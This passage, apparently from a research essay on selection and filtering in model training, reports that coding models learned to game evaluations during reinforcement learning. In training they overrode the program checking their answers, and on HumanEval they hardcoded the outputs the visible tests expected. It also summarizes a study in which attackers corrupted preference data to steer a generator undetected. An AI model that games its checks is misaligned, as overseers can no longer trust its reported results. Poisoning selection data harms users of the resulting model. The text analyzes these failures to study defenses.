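The rate of exploits on HumanEval rose in all three models during training. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it went from 0.04 before training to 0.41 at the end. In Qwen3-8B, it was still 0.03 after fine-tuning but reached 0.17 after reinforcement learning. In the training environment, the models overrode the program that checked their answers, whereas on HumanEval they wrote code that just returned the results the visible tests expected.

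These results are the strongest evidence against relying on a per-prompt cap. A bound calculated from the training prompts' pass rates cannot limit exploits on other tasks, where the starting model may have produced almost none. But the experiment does not compare a fixed threshold with ranking, and three models are too few to show how often exploits spread this way.

### When somebody corrupts the selection

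The flaws so far were accidental. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a loop that a competitor tries to sabotage. As in the work of Ferbach and colleagues, users choose among pictures and the generator trains on their choices. Now a fraction φ of the users are malicious and choose according to a different reward s. With many pictures per choice and exact fitting, the update is

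p_(t+1)(y) = p_t(y) × [ (1 − φ) e^(r(y)) / E_t[e^r] + φ e^(s(y)) / E_t[e^s] ].

Wei and Zhang prove that the average of e^r cannot fall as long as e^r and e^s have a non-negative covariance over the model's outputs. If the covariance is negative, this guarantee no longer holds, although the average may still rise. Suppose honest users score picture A one point above picture B, but a fifth of the users are malicious and score B two points above A. If both pictures start with equal shares, A's share rises over repeated training and settles at about 81%. Without the malicious users, it would reach 100%.

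A well-planned attack did more damage in the experiments with CIFAR-10 photographs. The simulated users gave airplanes 10 points, automobiles 9, and so on down to 1 for the last class. The attacker reversed 20% of the recorded preferences between pairs of pictures, choosing the ones that would do the most harm. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and trained on 25,000 selected with a reward model.

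The average reward fell steadily, and the generator eventually produced mostly the classes that users liked least. When the attacker reversed preferences at random, the reward rose slightly at first, then fluctuated, and it varied widely between runs. The pictures looked about as good as before, so a check of image quality would probably not have revealed the attack. Mixing real photographs into the training data restored the original balance of classes but did not move it toward the users' preferences.

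Most of the damage came from repetition. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five kinds of planned attack. A generator that produces all ten classes equally often averages 5.5, so one round of attack roughly cancelled the benefit of selection. Later rounds under attack lowered the average reward well below 5.5.

This fits the premise that repeated selection adds to the harm, but it doesn't show that a fixed threshold would prevent it, and Wei and Zhang did not test one. The attacker can choose new preferences to reverse for each new version of the generator, which changes the scorer in every round. Even a fixed threshold keeps removing outputs when the scorer changes.

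### What the cap costs when the reward is accurate

If the answers scoring 1.0 in the running example are the best translations, the true average stops at 0.81 with the threshold of 0.7 and reaches 1.00 with ranking, a difference of 0.19. If those answers are exploits, the true average ends 0.801 higher with the threshold than with ranking. A developer who thinks the probability of exploits is below about 19% would therefore expect a higher true average from ranking to the end than from this threshold.

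*When to use quantilization* similarly compares optimizing fully with imitating the starting distribution. If hidden losses cannot exceed a known limit, always picking the highest-scoring action also has a guarantee, and may be the better choice when that limit is low.

The developer can also choose an intermediate amount of selection. Two rounds of keeping the top tenth give a true average of 0.91 if the reward is accurate and 0.81 if it is flawed, which is better than the threshold of 0.7 in both cases. Ranking to the end has a higher expected value than two rounds only if the probability of exploits is below 10%. A fixed threshold of 0.85 produces the same model as those two rounds.
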